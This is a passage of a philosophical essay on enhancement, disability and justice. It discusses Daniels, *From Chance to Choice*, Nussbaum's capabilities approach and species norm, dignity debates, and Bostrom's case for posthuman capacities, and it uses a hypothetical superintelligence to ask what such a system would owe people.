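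Daniels replied in his chapter of *Justice and the Human Genome Project*, edited by Murphy and Lappé (1994). He expected genetic research to make the problem worse. If scientists identify the genes that put Billy among the shortest one per cent, people will be tempted to call them bad genes, and will find it hard to say why a hormone deficiency deserves treatment when those genes do not.

Daniels offers only what he calls a limited defence of the line. He agrees with his egalitarian critics that nobody deserves the results of the natural lottery, the chance distribution of talents and bodies at birth. The critics conclude that society should even out people's abilities wherever it can. Daniels would leave the abilities alone and limit the inequalities of income and position that they produce. He thinks this is closer to what people believe about equality, but adds that those beliefs may be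 too narrow, so the point is not conclusive.

The rest of Daniels's case is practical. Doctors can usually tell disease from normal variation by methods that everyone accepts, and most people already agree that curing disease is urgent and that cosmetic surgery is not. A rule with this much agreement behind it should be kept even if it looks arbitrary in a few cases. If every disadvantage in the natural lottery became a medical need, the list of needs would grow enormously, few people would think the new ones urgent, and support for meeting the old ones might weaken too. An ideal of equal opportunity that required so much would be discredited. Daniels keeps the natural baseline because it helps people agree, and he denies that there is anything magical about it.

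The later history of growth hormone counts against him here. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for healthy children whose short stature has no known cause, which Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly (2007) reported as controversial. *Growth Promotion Ethics and the Challenge to Resist Cosmetic Endocrinology* (2017) still called on doctors to agree on guidelines against treating the vast majority of short children. People could easily tell Billy from Johnny but disagreed about whether the difference should decide who gets the injections.

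Daniels also allows an exception that matters more for superintelligence than the rule does. He writes that if an inexpensive treatment improved children's cognitive abilities, so that they got far more out of school and the weaker pupils closed much of the gap with the others, there might be compelling reasons to provide it even though the children are not ill. So he treats the species norm as the limit of the argument from equal opportunity, not as a ceiling, and leaves room for other arguments. An AI that made enhancement cheap would also remove part of his reason for stopping at the norm, which is that going further asks too much of a society, but it would not remove his worry about agreement.

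### Katherine and Bill

*From Chance to Choice* (2000), which Daniels wrote with Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, moves the problem from medical care to hiring. In a hypothetical case, Katherine and Bill apply for the same management job. Katherine encloses a certificate from the company Opti-Gene, showing that she has bought genetic services to improve her memory and strengthen her immune system. Bill cannot afford such services. He complains that hiring her on this basis would violate equal opportunity, because jobs should go by merit. She answers that hiring by merit means choosing the best candidate, and that she is the best.

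The book sets out several meanings of equal opportunity. The weakest requires only that the law put no obstacles in the way of people with similar talents. A stronger one also opposes informal discrimination, such as by race or sex, and a still stronger one calls for making up for the bad luck of a poor start in life. Nobody has broken the law against Bill, and the employer may have no prejudice against him, so his complaint is about his start. But all these versions compare people with similar talents, and Katherine has used her money to make her talents better than his. Because they take talents as given and correct only what surrounds them, they cannot easily describe what has happened to Bill.

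Nussbaum (2002), in *Genética y Justicia*, explains how the book deals with this by comparing two conceptions of equal opportunity. The conception closer to Kant separates the person from the world. Society must arrange the world so that it respects everyone's dignity, and may tax the gifted to help the less gifted, but people's gifts remain part of who they are. The radical conception treats talents as resources like any others, to which their owners have no special right. At present the two differ little in practice, because governments can redistribute money but not abilities such as memory. If they could redistribute abilities, the radical conception would seem to require engineering a whole nation until everyone was equally able.

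The book argues that it would not. People disagree about what an ideally able person would be like because they disagree about the purpose of life. A monk and a stockbroker, for example, would want different abilities in a child. A state that respects both of them can't design people to fit either ideal. It may only secure the abilities that nearly every plan of life requires, and only up to a basic level. The Kantian conception leads to roughly the same conclusion, so there is no need to choose between the two.

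The argument works well against a state that wants to produce geniuses or athletes, but less well against Opti-Gene, because the monk and the stockbroker would both benefit from a better memory and protection from pneumonia. Differences in values help to show *which* abilities a state may promote without taking sides, but not *how much* of each it may promote. The argument has to take a basic level from elsewhere, mainly from the idea of normal functioning. Boorse's point about sprinters and weightlifters would fill this gap if every large gain in memory reduced something else that people value. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer might change if a superintelligence were doing the engineering.

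The authors know that their line between treatment and enhancement is open to objection. *The New Atlantis* quotes them as conceding that there is something "morally arbitrary" about helping people disadvantaged by disease while ignoring those with an unlucky but normal endowment. They still use the line to conclude that a fair health plan should offer everyone treatment for genetic defects that significantly reduce species-typical functioning. *Equality and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction*, a later critique, finds a troubling tension in the model and argues that neither of its two rationales justifies it.

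They are stricter about enhancement than Daniels was in 1994. As Nussbaum reports them, they suggest that the law might even forbid parents to buy extra intelligence or musical talent for their children, because otherwise the privileged would create better children than everyone else's. Since this objection is to unequal purchase, it would no longer apply, or would at least need a different basis, if an AI offered the same improvement to every child.

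### Groups that engineer themselves apart

*With Reproductive Freedom and Distributive Justice for All* (American Scientist, 2001) describes one of the book's opening scenarios, in which a religious cult plans to mass-produce embryos cloned from its leaders. The book takes the underlying possibility seriously. If ethnic or religious groups could select the traits they most admire in their descendants, generation after generation, humanity might divide into separate types, with no shared needs and abilities left to appeal to. In the book's view, this would threaten the foundations of morality. Nussbaum agrees and says the possibility gives us good reason to fear the future, but she finds it unclear what anyone should do to prevent such a division.

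The danger comes from the same respect for different values that the authors rely on to keep the state from designing people. Each group would be following its own idea of a good life. A guaranteed minimum would not stop them, since every new type of person might be healthy, educated and free to vote. The settlers of Nussbaum's Textualité lost their compassion through a change of opinion alone, and a change in their genes would be harder to undo.

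One person's tripled memory is a small change compared with this, but Nussbaum does not regard even Katherine's enhancements as trivial. She writes that a fast memory and good health are not superficial properties like a new haircut, and that once we can alter people this deeply, we begin to lose the idea of a constant human nature. She adds that we seem likely to lose notions such as human flourishing too. Her own list depends on such a notion, and she does not say what would replace it.

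### Nussbaum's review

Nussbaum first reviewed the book in *The New Republic* in December 2000. A longer version appeared in Spanish in 2002 in the philosophy journal *Isegoría*, under a title meaning "Genetics and justice: treating disease, respecting difference". She is enthusiastic about the book's method and impatient with much other writing on the subject. People who warn against "playing God", she says, forget that we already do so whenever we vaccinate a child. She considers nature a poor moral guide and quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that nature kills every living being once, an act human law treats as the worst crime. She is also annoyed that an American bioethics commission credited her with the idea of the separateness of persons and cited it against cloning. The idea, which long predates her, rules out policies that sacrifice one person for the general good, and she cannot see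 what that has to do with cloning.

Her one theoretical regret is that the authors keep using the language of capabilities but never examine the capabilities approach, which she thinks their own reasoning leads towards.

Nussbaum's real hesitation begins with disability. The authors argue that parents should not leave a child deaf or blind if doctors can prevent it. They say society can greatly reduce the disadvantage of deafness but not eliminate it, and they doubt that everyone should bear large costs because some parents value deaf culture. They want to fight the stigma directly and still cure the child. Nussbaum finds the reasoning sensible and says that this part of the book leaves its readers most perplexed.

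Nussbaum explains why by describing her daughter, who was born with a perceptual and motor impairment. Her daughter could read at two but could not tie her shoelaces until she was eight, and she has been mocked for the impairment throughout her life. Supposing that the cause was genetic, Nussbaum says that the impairment would clearly have put her daughter below the authors' threshold of normal functioning, and that any decent mother would have accepted a genetic repair beforehand. Yet she does not now wish that she had had a different child, or even that this child had been repaired. Her daughter is funny, energetic and entirely independent, and Nussbaum cannot separate that character from the struggles that formed it. When her daughter heard what the authors recommend, she said that they would have preferred her not to be born, and Nussbaum thinks that in a sense this is true.

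The two judgments are consistent, because before the birth there is only a prospect of difficulty, which a parent has every reason to prevent, while afterwards there is a person whom the parent loves. Taken alone, the story gives no reason to refuse the repair, and Nussbaum asks who could refuse to spare a child that suffering. She is troubled by what happens when every parent makes the same reasonable choice. Nobody would be odd any more, and she asks where such a society would find its artists and intellectuals.

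Nussbaum considers a good reply to her own argument, which is that injustice has also made many people wise and interesting. In E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice*, the hero would have been a dull stockbroker if he had not been homosexual in a hostile society, and nobody would preserve the hostility for the sake of such improvements. Nussbaum agrees, but says that in that case society was at least beginning to attack the prejudice instead of trying to eliminate homosexuality. She does not expect it to do the same for people who are short, clumsy or bad at sport, or for women with small breasts. Parents in this position, such as Billy's, can fix their child before birth but cannot fix the other children at school, so good parents will feel obliged to fix the child.

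### What she accepts and what she leaves open

Nussbaum says she has no good alternative to the authors' proposals. She thinks they are right to make a core of common human abilities the threshold for genetic medicine and to protect the plurality of life plans above it, and she does not ask for a ban on the interventions they recommend. But she warns that parents are probably poor judges of what belongs in that core and may pursue normality at the expense of much that is good in human life. She proposes a public culture that sees many supposed disabilities as valuable forms of human life, so that parents anxious for a normal child will think twice.

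This commits her to a minimum but to no upper limit. It does not quite commit her to letting everyone enhance as they please. "Protecting the plurality of life plans" could mean leaving people free to pursue their own plans, including by genetic means. It could also mean preventing anyone, including parents and companies, from using genetics to impose one pattern on everybody. For an adult choosing for herself, such as the bookkeeper, the two readings have much the same result. They conflict for a child whose parents want the fashionable improvements. Nussbaum's distrust of parents suggests that she would lean towards protecting the child from those improvements, though she does not say so. She reports the suggestion of a legal ban on some enhancements without endorsing it or objecting.

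She also says nothing about adults who enhance themselves, or about an enhancement that everyone could have for free. Like the authors, she leaves the quarrel between Katherine and Bill unresolved. Although she has strong views on competition, she does not discuss whether Bill would have to visit Opti-Gene to keep up, or consider that the average would rise if most people went.

The largest gap concerns the threshold. The authors identify the core abilities with species-typical functioning, and Nussbaum accepts a core without saying whether she would draw it in the same place. Her daughter's case suggests that she should not. A person can fall below the norm for tying shoelaces and still think, love, play and plan her own life, and it is hard to name an item on Nussbaum's list that the impairment itself took away. The mockery did affect an item on the list, the social conditions for self-respect.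 An AI that followed the species norm would have offered to correct the girl's impairment, while one that followed the list would have had a duty to first do something about the people who laughed at her.

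## The species norm in disability and animal justice, 2006 to 2023

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum gave the human species a much larger part in her theory than it had in her review of the genetics book. She uses a species norm, the characteristic life of a species, to decide what justice owes its members. Her norm is a standard for whole lives, whereas Daniels's biological norm measured how well patients' bodies worked. For human beings, the content of her norm is the list of ten capabilities. In her view, people with severe cognitive disabilities have a claim to the entire list. She also applies the species norm to other animals, with a separate standard for each species.

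### One list for every citizen

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argues against social contract theory, which derives principles of justice from an agreement that people would make for their mutual advantage. In Rawls's version, the parties to the agreement are roughly equal in strength and intelligence. Nussbaum accepts most of his conclusions about the people his theory covers, but she thinks it cannot do justice to people with disabilities, the poorest nations or nonhuman animals.

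In *Disability and the Social Contract*, a review of Nussbaum's book, the philosopher Anita Silvers and the legal scholar Michael Ashley Stein (2007) explain her criticism of contract theory. On their account, the theory treats the people who choose the principles and the people whom the principles protect as the same group, so someone who cannot bargain has no claims of her own. Others may still treat her generously, but for their own reasons, such as freeing her relatives to go to work. In her Tanner lectures, Nussbaum (2003) had blamed part of the trouble on Rawls's idea of a person as a rational being, which she thought also gave a poor account of how "normal" people grow up, mature and decline. A bookkeeper who could have taken part in Rawls's agreement at forty could not do so with advanced dementia, though she would then need more from other people than ever.

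Nussbaum starts from what people need and sets the same political goal for everyone. In the 2008 essay, she argues that letting some citizens but not others vote and hold property would be an intolerable violation of equal respect. She adds that a lower target for people with disabilities would weaken the incentive to develop their abilities as far as possible. Her remaining reason is that all citizens live among human beings. Philosophers sometimes compare a child with a severe cognitive disability to a chimpanzee of similar abilities. Nussbaum calls the comparison profoundly misleading, because the child has "no option of going off to live happily with the chimps". Her parents and carers are human, and any lover or children she has will be too.

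Some people will not reach the threshold whatever support they get. Nussbaum insists that they still have every entitlement on the list, and that a guardian should help with those they cannot exercise alone. For example, a woman with a profound cognitive disability still gets a vote. Her guardian asks what she wants if possible, and otherwise makes the best choice he can for her. Nussbaum wants guardians in as few areas of life as possible, and wants them to help people decide, rather than decide for them, wherever they can.

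### Sesha Kittay

Nussbaum discusses two boys, Jamie Bérubé and her nephew Arthur, alongside Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. Sesha has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, and she loves pretty dresses, hugging her parents and dancing to music in her wheelchair. Jamie has Down syndrome, is witty, and likes B. B. King and the Beatles. Arthur has Asperger and Tourette syndromes, understands relativity and has few social skills. Nussbaum doubts that any of the three will earn enough to repay what society spends on their education, but she thinks this makes no difference to what society owes them. Jamie and Arthur will probably be able to work and act as citizens. Sesha is capable of affection and play, but Nussbaum does not expect her to reach the threshold for practical reason.

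Nussbaum considers Sesha's condition a misfortune, though it would not be one for a contented chimpanzee with similar powers. In *Frontiers of Justice* she concludes that if a treatment could raise Sesha to the threshold, society should provide and pay for it, because it is good for a human being to be able to function in these ways. She adds that a decent society would also correct the genetic causes of such severe impairments before birth, if doctors could do so.

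An AI that could cure every disease would therefore owe Sesha the cure. Few of Nussbaum's statements have so definite an implication for such an AI, but this one has limits. Sesha should be treated because she is below the threshold, and that reason no longer applies once she reaches it. Silvers and Stein likewise read the book as requiring society to develop each child's potential only up to the species-typical threshold. The claim also concerns only impairments as severe as Sesha's, so it does not require the AI to make Arthur more sociable. Nussbaum had already said that she did not wish anyone had repaired her own daughter.

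Curing Sesha as an adult would change her more than a tripled memory would change the bookkeeper. She would gain the ability to plan a life after decades without it, and she cannot say beforehand whether she wants that. Aristotle's argument about wishing a friend to be a god seems to apply, because the good we wish her must be one she can have as the person she is. But a cure that let her reason need not take away her love of music or of her parents, which anyone who knows her would look for afterwards. Nussbaum's rule that people should choose their own functionings gives little guidance, because Sesha cannot yet make this choice and her guardian would have to make it for her. Prevention before birth would override nobody's wishes, though Kittay would have had a very different daughter.

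The utilitarian Mark Stein, who is not Silvers's co-author, objects in *Nussbaum* (2009) to the resources this would take. He reads Nussbaum as giving absolute priority to people below the threshold. On his reading, if they cannot reach every capability, society must still provide "as many of them, and as fully, as is possible", and no benefit to people above the threshold can justify holding anything back. Stein points out that some people could always be helped further but would remain below the threshold even if society spent all its resources on them. He says that Nussbaum has never confronted this problem. He also finds no principle in her work for choosing between two people who are both below the threshold.

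A superintelligence that made care cheap would remove much of the complaint about cost, but it might still have to decide whom to help first. Nussbaum's priority would require it to give Sesha everything that could help her, even slightly, before tripling the bookkeeper's memory. Stein, a utilitarian, would first help whichever of them stood to gain more.

### Does the norm rank lives?

Silvers and Stein doubt that Nussbaum's theory fully acknowledges the humanity of people who cannot reach its threshold. They cite the passage in which she treats a flourishing human life, one worthy of human dignity, as impossible for Sesha. They conclude that Nussbaum regards people in Sesha's position as tragic cases and, in that respect, as not fully human.

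Kittay disputes both the judgment of her daughter Sesha's life and the reasoning behind it. In *Learning from My Daughter* (2019) she argues that Sesha has a good life without the powers of reason that philosophers usually consider necessary for one. She also denies that anyone's moral worth depends on their capacities. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she bases equality on the fact that every person is some mother's child, so an insult to Sesha is also an insult to those who care for her.

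Nussbaum can reply that a person's worth is separate from the quality of her life. Just as prison harms a prisoner without lowering his worth, Sesha's life can lack something important without her mattering any less. The lack explains why other people must devote so much to her. This is a good answer to the charge that the norm excludes Sesha, but a weaker answer to the charge of ranking, because it still implies that her life falls short in ways that matter. Kittay, who knows Sesha's life far better than Nussbaum does, denies this.

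The Australian philosopher Linda Barclay defends part of the structure Nussbaum relies on. In *Disability, Respect and Justice* (2010), she argues that giving people resources because of a natural disadvantage need not be disrespectful, and that ending discrimination would not by itself give disabled people everything they are due. She is more critical of political philosophers in *Disability with Dignity* (2018), where she argues that their theories of justice and human rights often fail to clearly support what disabled people ask for, and focuses on the particular indignities disabled people experience.

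Silvers and Stein also foresee practical harm. A society that sets a standard for everyone may stigmatise those who cannot meet it. Those who can meet it often have to endure pain or hard work to do so, and many people who have had surgery to look more normal do not think it was worth it. Nussbaum would let people refuse, but a society that identifies capabilities with the good may blame those who do. They give the example of cochlear implants. Once the devices could give deaf people access to speech, others pressured them to use the implants instead of sign-language interpreters, because this made them less of a burden. Silvers and Stein add that Nussbaum does not require societies to bring disabled people into ordinary social life. Someone could defend isolating them as protection from humiliation, although isolation may make abuse more likely.

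Nussbaum's approach offers some protection against these dangers. Self-respect is on her list, and she had already called for a public culture that values many supposed disabilities. The list also names what a person can do and leaves open how she does it. *From Human Nature to Moral Judgments* (Harnacke 2015), which examines disability and enhancement together, discusses the sprinter Oscar Pistorius, who ran on carbon-fibre blades. In most situations people would have called him disabled, but when he qualified for the Olympics his opponents complained that the blades gave him an unfair advantage. Pistorius is hard to classify by a standard of typical legs, but he clearly has the capability on Nussbaum's list, which is the ability to move freely from place to place.

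A superintelligence would probably increase the pressure that Silvers and Stein describe. Deaf people can now cite the risk and effort of surgery when they decline an implant. If the cure were free and painless, they could cite only their preference, which other people might find harder to respect. People who declined to have their memory tripled could face the same pressure, but the species norm would support their refusal, because they could answer that they already have everything a human life requires.

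### Who has human dignity

Nussbaum says in her 2008 essay that her views on who has dignity have evolved. Her early work based political entitlements on basic capabilities, a person's untrained powers. She knew that people had wrongly claimed that women, racial minorities and people with disabilities lacked these powers, so she advised proceeding as if everyone had them all. By 2008 she thought this was still the right practice but no longer an adequate theory. If dignity depended on reason, or on any other single capacity, some people with severe disabilities would not have it.

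Nussbaum's new answer is that someone born to human parents has full and equal human dignity if she has at least one basic capability from an "open-ended disjunction", a set of alternatives that can always be extended. Society owes everyone who qualifies all ten items on the capabilities list. Sesha qualifies through her affection alone. The bookkeeper would qualify even in the last stages of dementia if she still took comfort from her husband's voice. Nussbaum excludes people in a persistent vegetative state and anencephalic children, because "there is no striving there".

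Diana Schaub, a political scientist and member of the President's Council on Bioethics, attacked this account in her *Commentary on Nussbaum, Shell, and Kass*, published in the same volume, the Council's *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008). She argues that Nussbaum makes humanity "an acquired not an inherited quality", so that those who have not acquired enough of it may lose the protection of their lives. She thinks it perverse to give people in their prime a right to bicycle paths while refusing to protect every human life. She also objects that Nussbaum seems to think only governments can debase people, whereas Kant believed that people can degrade themselves. She expects the guardians who cast proxy votes to "vote for the party of entitlements". Schaub holds instead that a human being is present from conception to death. In her view, the embryo develops continuously from within, and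 no capacity it gains along the way suddenly makes it human.

Nussbaum attaches dignity to untrained capacities, which newborn babies have without achieving anything, so the charge that she makes dignity something people acquire is not quite fair. Her reason for proxy votes is equal citizenship, which the joke about them does not address. But Schaub is right that any minimum of capacity excludes some members of the species. Nussbaum also makes sentience a condition of having any moral claims, and admits she has "no very solid argument" for this.

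Schaub's own criterion is hard to apply to altered human beings. She says that we can tell a human embryo from those of other species partly by its 46 chromosomes. A strict count would exclude a child whose parents had added an artificial chromosome, and it would also exclude Jamie Bérubé, since people with Down syndrome usually have 47. Schaub obviously does not mean to exclude Jamie, so she must have a looser idea of human kind in mind, but she does not indicate how much alteration it would allow.

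### A descendant, an upload and a woman without grief

A girl born many generations after her family began to alter its genes might remember everything she reads, see colours that we cannot, and expect to live for three hundred years. Under Nussbaum's account, she has human dignity if her parents were human, and they were human if theirs were. However far the alterations go, the account covers every child in the family unless she has no basic capabilities at all.

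Cano Rodríguez (2024), in *Building, disassembling, and reconstructing humans' entitlement to a dignified life*, points out a difficulty at the start of the same chain. The first human beings had no human parents, so if human parentage is a necessary condition, they had no claim to a life with dignity. He also notes that people in a vegetative state can have children, and thinks it unreasonable that parents without human dignity should produce a child who has it. To include the first human beings, he would replace human parentage with possession of genetic information found only in our species.

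That change would cover the first human beings but exclude the last ones, since the altered girl would lose her standing once her genes ceased to be distinctively human. It is simpler to count as human anyone who belongs to the human line of descent, whatever her condition, and to accept that the line had to start somewhere. This covers the girl and the children of vegetative parents. It would fail only if "human" meant belonging to a biological species and the girl's family had become a new species in some generation nobody could identify.

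An uploaded mind is harder to classify. Suppose a computer runs a detailed copy of the bookkeeper's brain after her death. The copy has no genes, so Cano Rodríguez's criterion excludes it. If it is the bookkeeper herself, continuing in another form, she is still her parents' child. If it is a new being that resembles her, it has no parents in the ordinary sense. But Nussbaum's formula does not limit human dignity to those it covers. Her remarks on cloning suggest that an unusual origin would not trouble her, since "the basis of dignity is the person's strivings", and a clone has these as much as anyone.

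Whether the upload feels anything matters more to Nussbaum. It would have no claims without sentience, however well it talked, but a sentient upload would have some kind of dignity, because she holds that the world contains many kinds. She sets the minimum for animals in much the same way as for people. *Martha Nussbaum*, a set of teaching notes on her essay about animals, lists emotion and affiliation, reasoning, and possibly play and tool use among the capacities she considers. But she always describes reason as the reason of an animal, one that needs things, grows up and declines. An upload might do none of this, and items such as bodily health would then need a new meaning or would have none. The argument about the chimpanzees still gives the upload a claim to the rest of the list, because it would go on living among human beings and would need friends, property and a vote.

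Suppose a woman asks the AI to remove her capacity for grief. She keeps her human dignity, because she has plenty of other basic capabilities. But unlike the Amish citizen who does not vote but could do so tomorrow, she has given up the capability itself, and Nussbaum's list includes the ability to grieve at the absence of those we love. Philosophy Now's review of *Frontiers of Justice* draws a similar conclusion about practical reason, that a human being totally deprived of it would have a life correspondingly less than a truly dignified human life.

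Nussbaum lets adults live unhealthily and even choose death, so she would presumably not let a government force the woman to regain her capacity for grief. The government's duty would be to offer to restore it whenever the woman asked. A parent who had the capacity removed from a child could not appeal to this freedom, because Nussbaum allows compulsion in childhood to protect the capabilities of the future adult.

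### Language for a child and for a chimpanzee

Nussbaum uses the species norm to decide how much an ability matters. Language is extremely valuable for life among human beings, so we should make the greatest possible effort to teach it to every human child. Many chimpanzees can learn some language too, but among chimpanzees it is "a frill rather than something central to their life", so nobody has to spend money on teaching it to all of them, even if we have duties to develop the capabilities of animals.

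The bookkeeper's tripled memory looks like a frill in this sense. She might enjoy it, but human life as it now is does not require it. The example gives no reason to withhold it from her, just as Nussbaum gives no reason to stop a chimpanzee from learning signs. Whether something is a frill also depends on the community. If chimpanzees began to settle quarrels by talking, one that could not talk would be badly off.

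*Justice for Animals* (2023) extends the idea to other animals. Nussbaum rejects the strategy of protecting apes or elephants because they resemble us, since it makes human beings the measure of every other species. She asks instead what each kind of animal characteristically tries to do, and holds that it should have a real opportunity to do it. In principle every species would have its own list, drawn up by people who know its life well, with the broad headings of the human list as a rough guide. She praises a 2016 ruling in which an American appeals court faulted the government's approval of a navy sonar programme. The noise disturbed the way whales feed, migrate and communicate, and this counted as harm even where it caused no injury. Nussbaum holds that claims to justice belong to individual animals rather than species, and only to sentient ones. Her provisional boundary leaves out sharks,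 corals and nearly all insects.

None of these lists ranks one species above another. A whale is not a failed elephant, and its list does not contain walking.

### Would an enhanced population have its own list?

This way of thinking suggests that a sufficiently altered population might need its own list. People who lived for three hundred years and could sense one another's moods directly might have a characteristic life as different from ours as ours is from a chimpanzee's. Judging them by the ten items could then be the kind of mistake Nussbaum warns against, because it would use ordinary human beings as the measure. Goldin, who uses Nussbaum's capabilities to identify a human essence that deserves protection, would presumably see such a population as a loss. *Justice for Animals* gives that view little support. If no form of life is a defective version of another, it is not wrong in itself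 for a new one to appear, though people may do wrong in bringing it about.

But Nussbaum ties the human list to the community in which people live, and enhanced people would at first live among unenhanced parents, colleagues and lovers. They would also share a state with them, which gives her a strong reason to keep a single list. A separate list for enhanced citizens would create two classes of citizen with different basic entitlements, which she refuses to accept for people with disabilities. Her separate lists for animals do not raise this problem, because animals do not vote.

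The answer could change if a group, like the cult in *From Chance to Choice* that planned to clone its leaders, lived apart for centuries until its members had no ordinary human beings in their lives. Nussbaum's reasoning would then support a separate list for the group. That list would probably share many of our headings, since she expects even very different animals to need health, company and play, but the headings might require quite different things. A memory three times as large as ours could be as necessary for the group's members as language is for a human child.

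A child born into that society with an ordinary human memory would be in Sesha's position. She could not go and live among people like herself, and everyone she loved would rely on an ability she lacked. The AI would then owe her the tripled memory, which it had not owed the bookkeeper, for the same reason that Nussbaum says society would owe Sesha a cure.

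## The case for capacities beyond the human range, 2004 to 2019

Nussbaum's reasoning shows why a society of people with enormous memories would owe such a memory to a child born without one, but it gives no reason to want such a society. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, tried to supply a reason in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He argues that some lives far beyond the human range would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit from coming to live one. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford had reached a similar conclusion in 2004, starting from Nussbaum's list. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, welcomes enhancement up to about the human maximum but rejects anything far beyond it.

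### What makes someone posthuman

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity that greatly exceeds what any living human could attain without new technology. He has three kinds in mind. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special abilities such as an ear for music or a sense of humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people.

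One such capacity is enough to make someone posthuman, so a woman who kept the vigour of a thirty-year-old until she was 200 would count even if she were ordinary in every other way. Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who died at 122, would not, because her vigour had declined long before her death. The bookkeeper would count only if tripling her memory made it far better than that of anyone else alive.

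Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and he allows that certain people might do better to stay as they are. He means good for the person living the life, and he assumes that humans and posthumans have the same moral status. He sets aside whether anyone can create posthumans, what it would cost and how it would affect society. So a reader could accept the whole paper and still share Bill's complaint about losing a job to Katherine.

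### Up to a 170th birthday

The paper centres on a story of gradual change. At first you have more energy, a bad knee heals and you can follow arguments that you used to find too hard. Your friends find you better company. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play the saxophone in a jazz band and write a novel. All of this lies within the human range. Later you celebrate your 170th birthday, feeling stronger than ever. You speak a language that has grown out of English and can express thoughts no unaltered person could have. You and your friends play a new game that combines dance, humour and virtual reality and stretches you to your limit. Bostrom admits that he can imagine very little beyond this point.

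The story is persuasive because it has no obvious stopping point. If every step up to the human maximum makes life better, it would be odd if the next one did nothing. Bostrom supports this with evidence about what people already want. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking. He concludes that what people say about long life is a poor guide to what they would choose. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. Bostrom thinks very old people can judge better than the young whether life at their age is worth living.

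His evidence about cognition is thinner and, as he acknowledges, comes from his own observation. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. A hundred dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but gains in ability do not seem to lose value in the same way. For emotion he offers mainly a comparison with children, who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. We might be equally ignorant of what posthumans feel.

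These arguments support small extensions of human capacities much better than large ones. A healthy ninety-year-old woman's wish for another year is good evidence about the value of living to 91 but poor evidence about living to 170. Bostrom also concedes that some people may be gifted because they so wanted to be, in which case their eagerness is little evidence of the gift's value. He presents the argument as plausible rather than conclusive, and it is plausible. Anyone who thinks extra understanding stops being worth having exactly at the present human maximum needs to explain why the limit would fall there.

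Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains great riches. In the same way, far more kinds of life are possible with posthuman capacities than without them, so some of the best lives are probably posthuman. But so much land probably contains deserts too, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The analogy is a better argument for having a few people explore posthuman life than for making everyone posthuman.

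### Haydn, the clover and the growing child

A posthuman life could be very good without being good for anyone who is human now. Joe Bloggs may think the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own, but he cannot become Haydn without losing his memories, goals and personality, and then he would no longer exist to enjoy that life. Aristotle had a similar worry about wishing a friend to be a god. Bostrom answers that a person who becomes posthuman need not lose any of these things. She has the best chance of remaining herself if the change is gradual, if it adds abilities without removing old ones, and if she freely chooses each step. It also helps if she keeps many of her relationships and can fit the change into her life story.

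Bostrom does not require every case to meet all these conditions, because other great changes do not. People emigrate, change careers, convert to new religions and, above all, grow up. An adult has far greater powers than she had as an infant, remembers nothing of infancy and can no longer pick up a language without an accent. Nobody regrets this change, even if it counts as the loss of a person. If it does not, Bostrom sees no reason to think that an adult would be lost by becoming posthuman.

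The comparison is weaker for adults than for children, who have few settled commitments to lose. Bostrom discusses a man devoted to his wife, whose dearest wish is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom agrees that the change might be bad for this man but treats him as a special case. Yet many marriages and friendships rest on an unspoken expectation that both people will age at about the same rate and understand the same jokes. The bookkeeper's husband may not object to her tripled memory but still find it hard to live with.

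Bostrom also considers an objection that resembles Nussbaum's species norm. The objection is that becoming a rhododendron would not be good for a clover, because a clover does well by living as clovers do, and perhaps the same holds for human beings. He replies that a plant has interests only in a metaphorical sense, whereas a person's interests depend partly on what she cares about. A farmer ought to look after her crops, but being a farmer gives her no reason to remain one. Likewise, a human being needs sleep, but that need would be no reason against changing so that she no longer needed it.

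This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the species norm to tell people what they must remain. Nussbaum uses the norm mainly to say what others owe them, so the reply does not undermine her claims about Sesha's cure. Bostrom also notes that if the human good lies in reason, as Aristotle's followers say, a better reasoner could achieve more of it. Nussbaum would reply that Aristotle's rational creature is also an animal that needs other people. But the posthumans Bostrom imagines, unlike gods, could also be vulnerable, dependent and limited, which removes most of the objection she drew from Calypso's offer.

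### Dignity after enhancement

Two of the best-known opponents of radical enhancement based their case on human dignity. Leon Kass, the first chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, thought that every kind of creature has a given nature that we ought to respect. He wrote that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that turning him into more than a man might do so too. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama was more concerned about equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argued that equal rights rest on an essential quality that all human beings share, which he called Factor X. People who altered themselves until they lost it might see no reason to respect everyone else's rights.

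In his 2005 paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom replies to Kass that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that human nature includes a readiness for murder and racism. We therefore have to decide which gifts to keep, and the fact that they were given cannot settle that. Nussbaum also holds this view, and it leaves Kass's cockroach example with little force. Improving a man's memory would take away nothing on her list, unlike turning him into a cockroach, which would take away nearly everything.

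Kass and Fukuyama both drew on Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose people are contented and shallow. Bostrom objects that the novel's rulers deliberately stunt their subjects, so it is not about enhancement. In *We Can Flourish as More than Human*, Blackford (2004) makes the related point that the rulers got rid of suffering by getting rid of love, friendship, serious art and most science. A drug that made everyone happy but took those things away would fail Nussbaum's test even if nobody complained.

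In reply to Fukuyama, Bostrom distinguishes dignity as a moral status, which all persons have equally, from dignity as an excellence, which people have in different degrees, as when someone bears misfortune with dignity. Posthumans could share our moral status and perhaps have more of the excellence. Societies have already extended full rights to people they once excluded, without first having to discover a Factor X. Bostrom adds that a hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman, since we live about three times as long as hunter-gatherers did and know the age of the universe.

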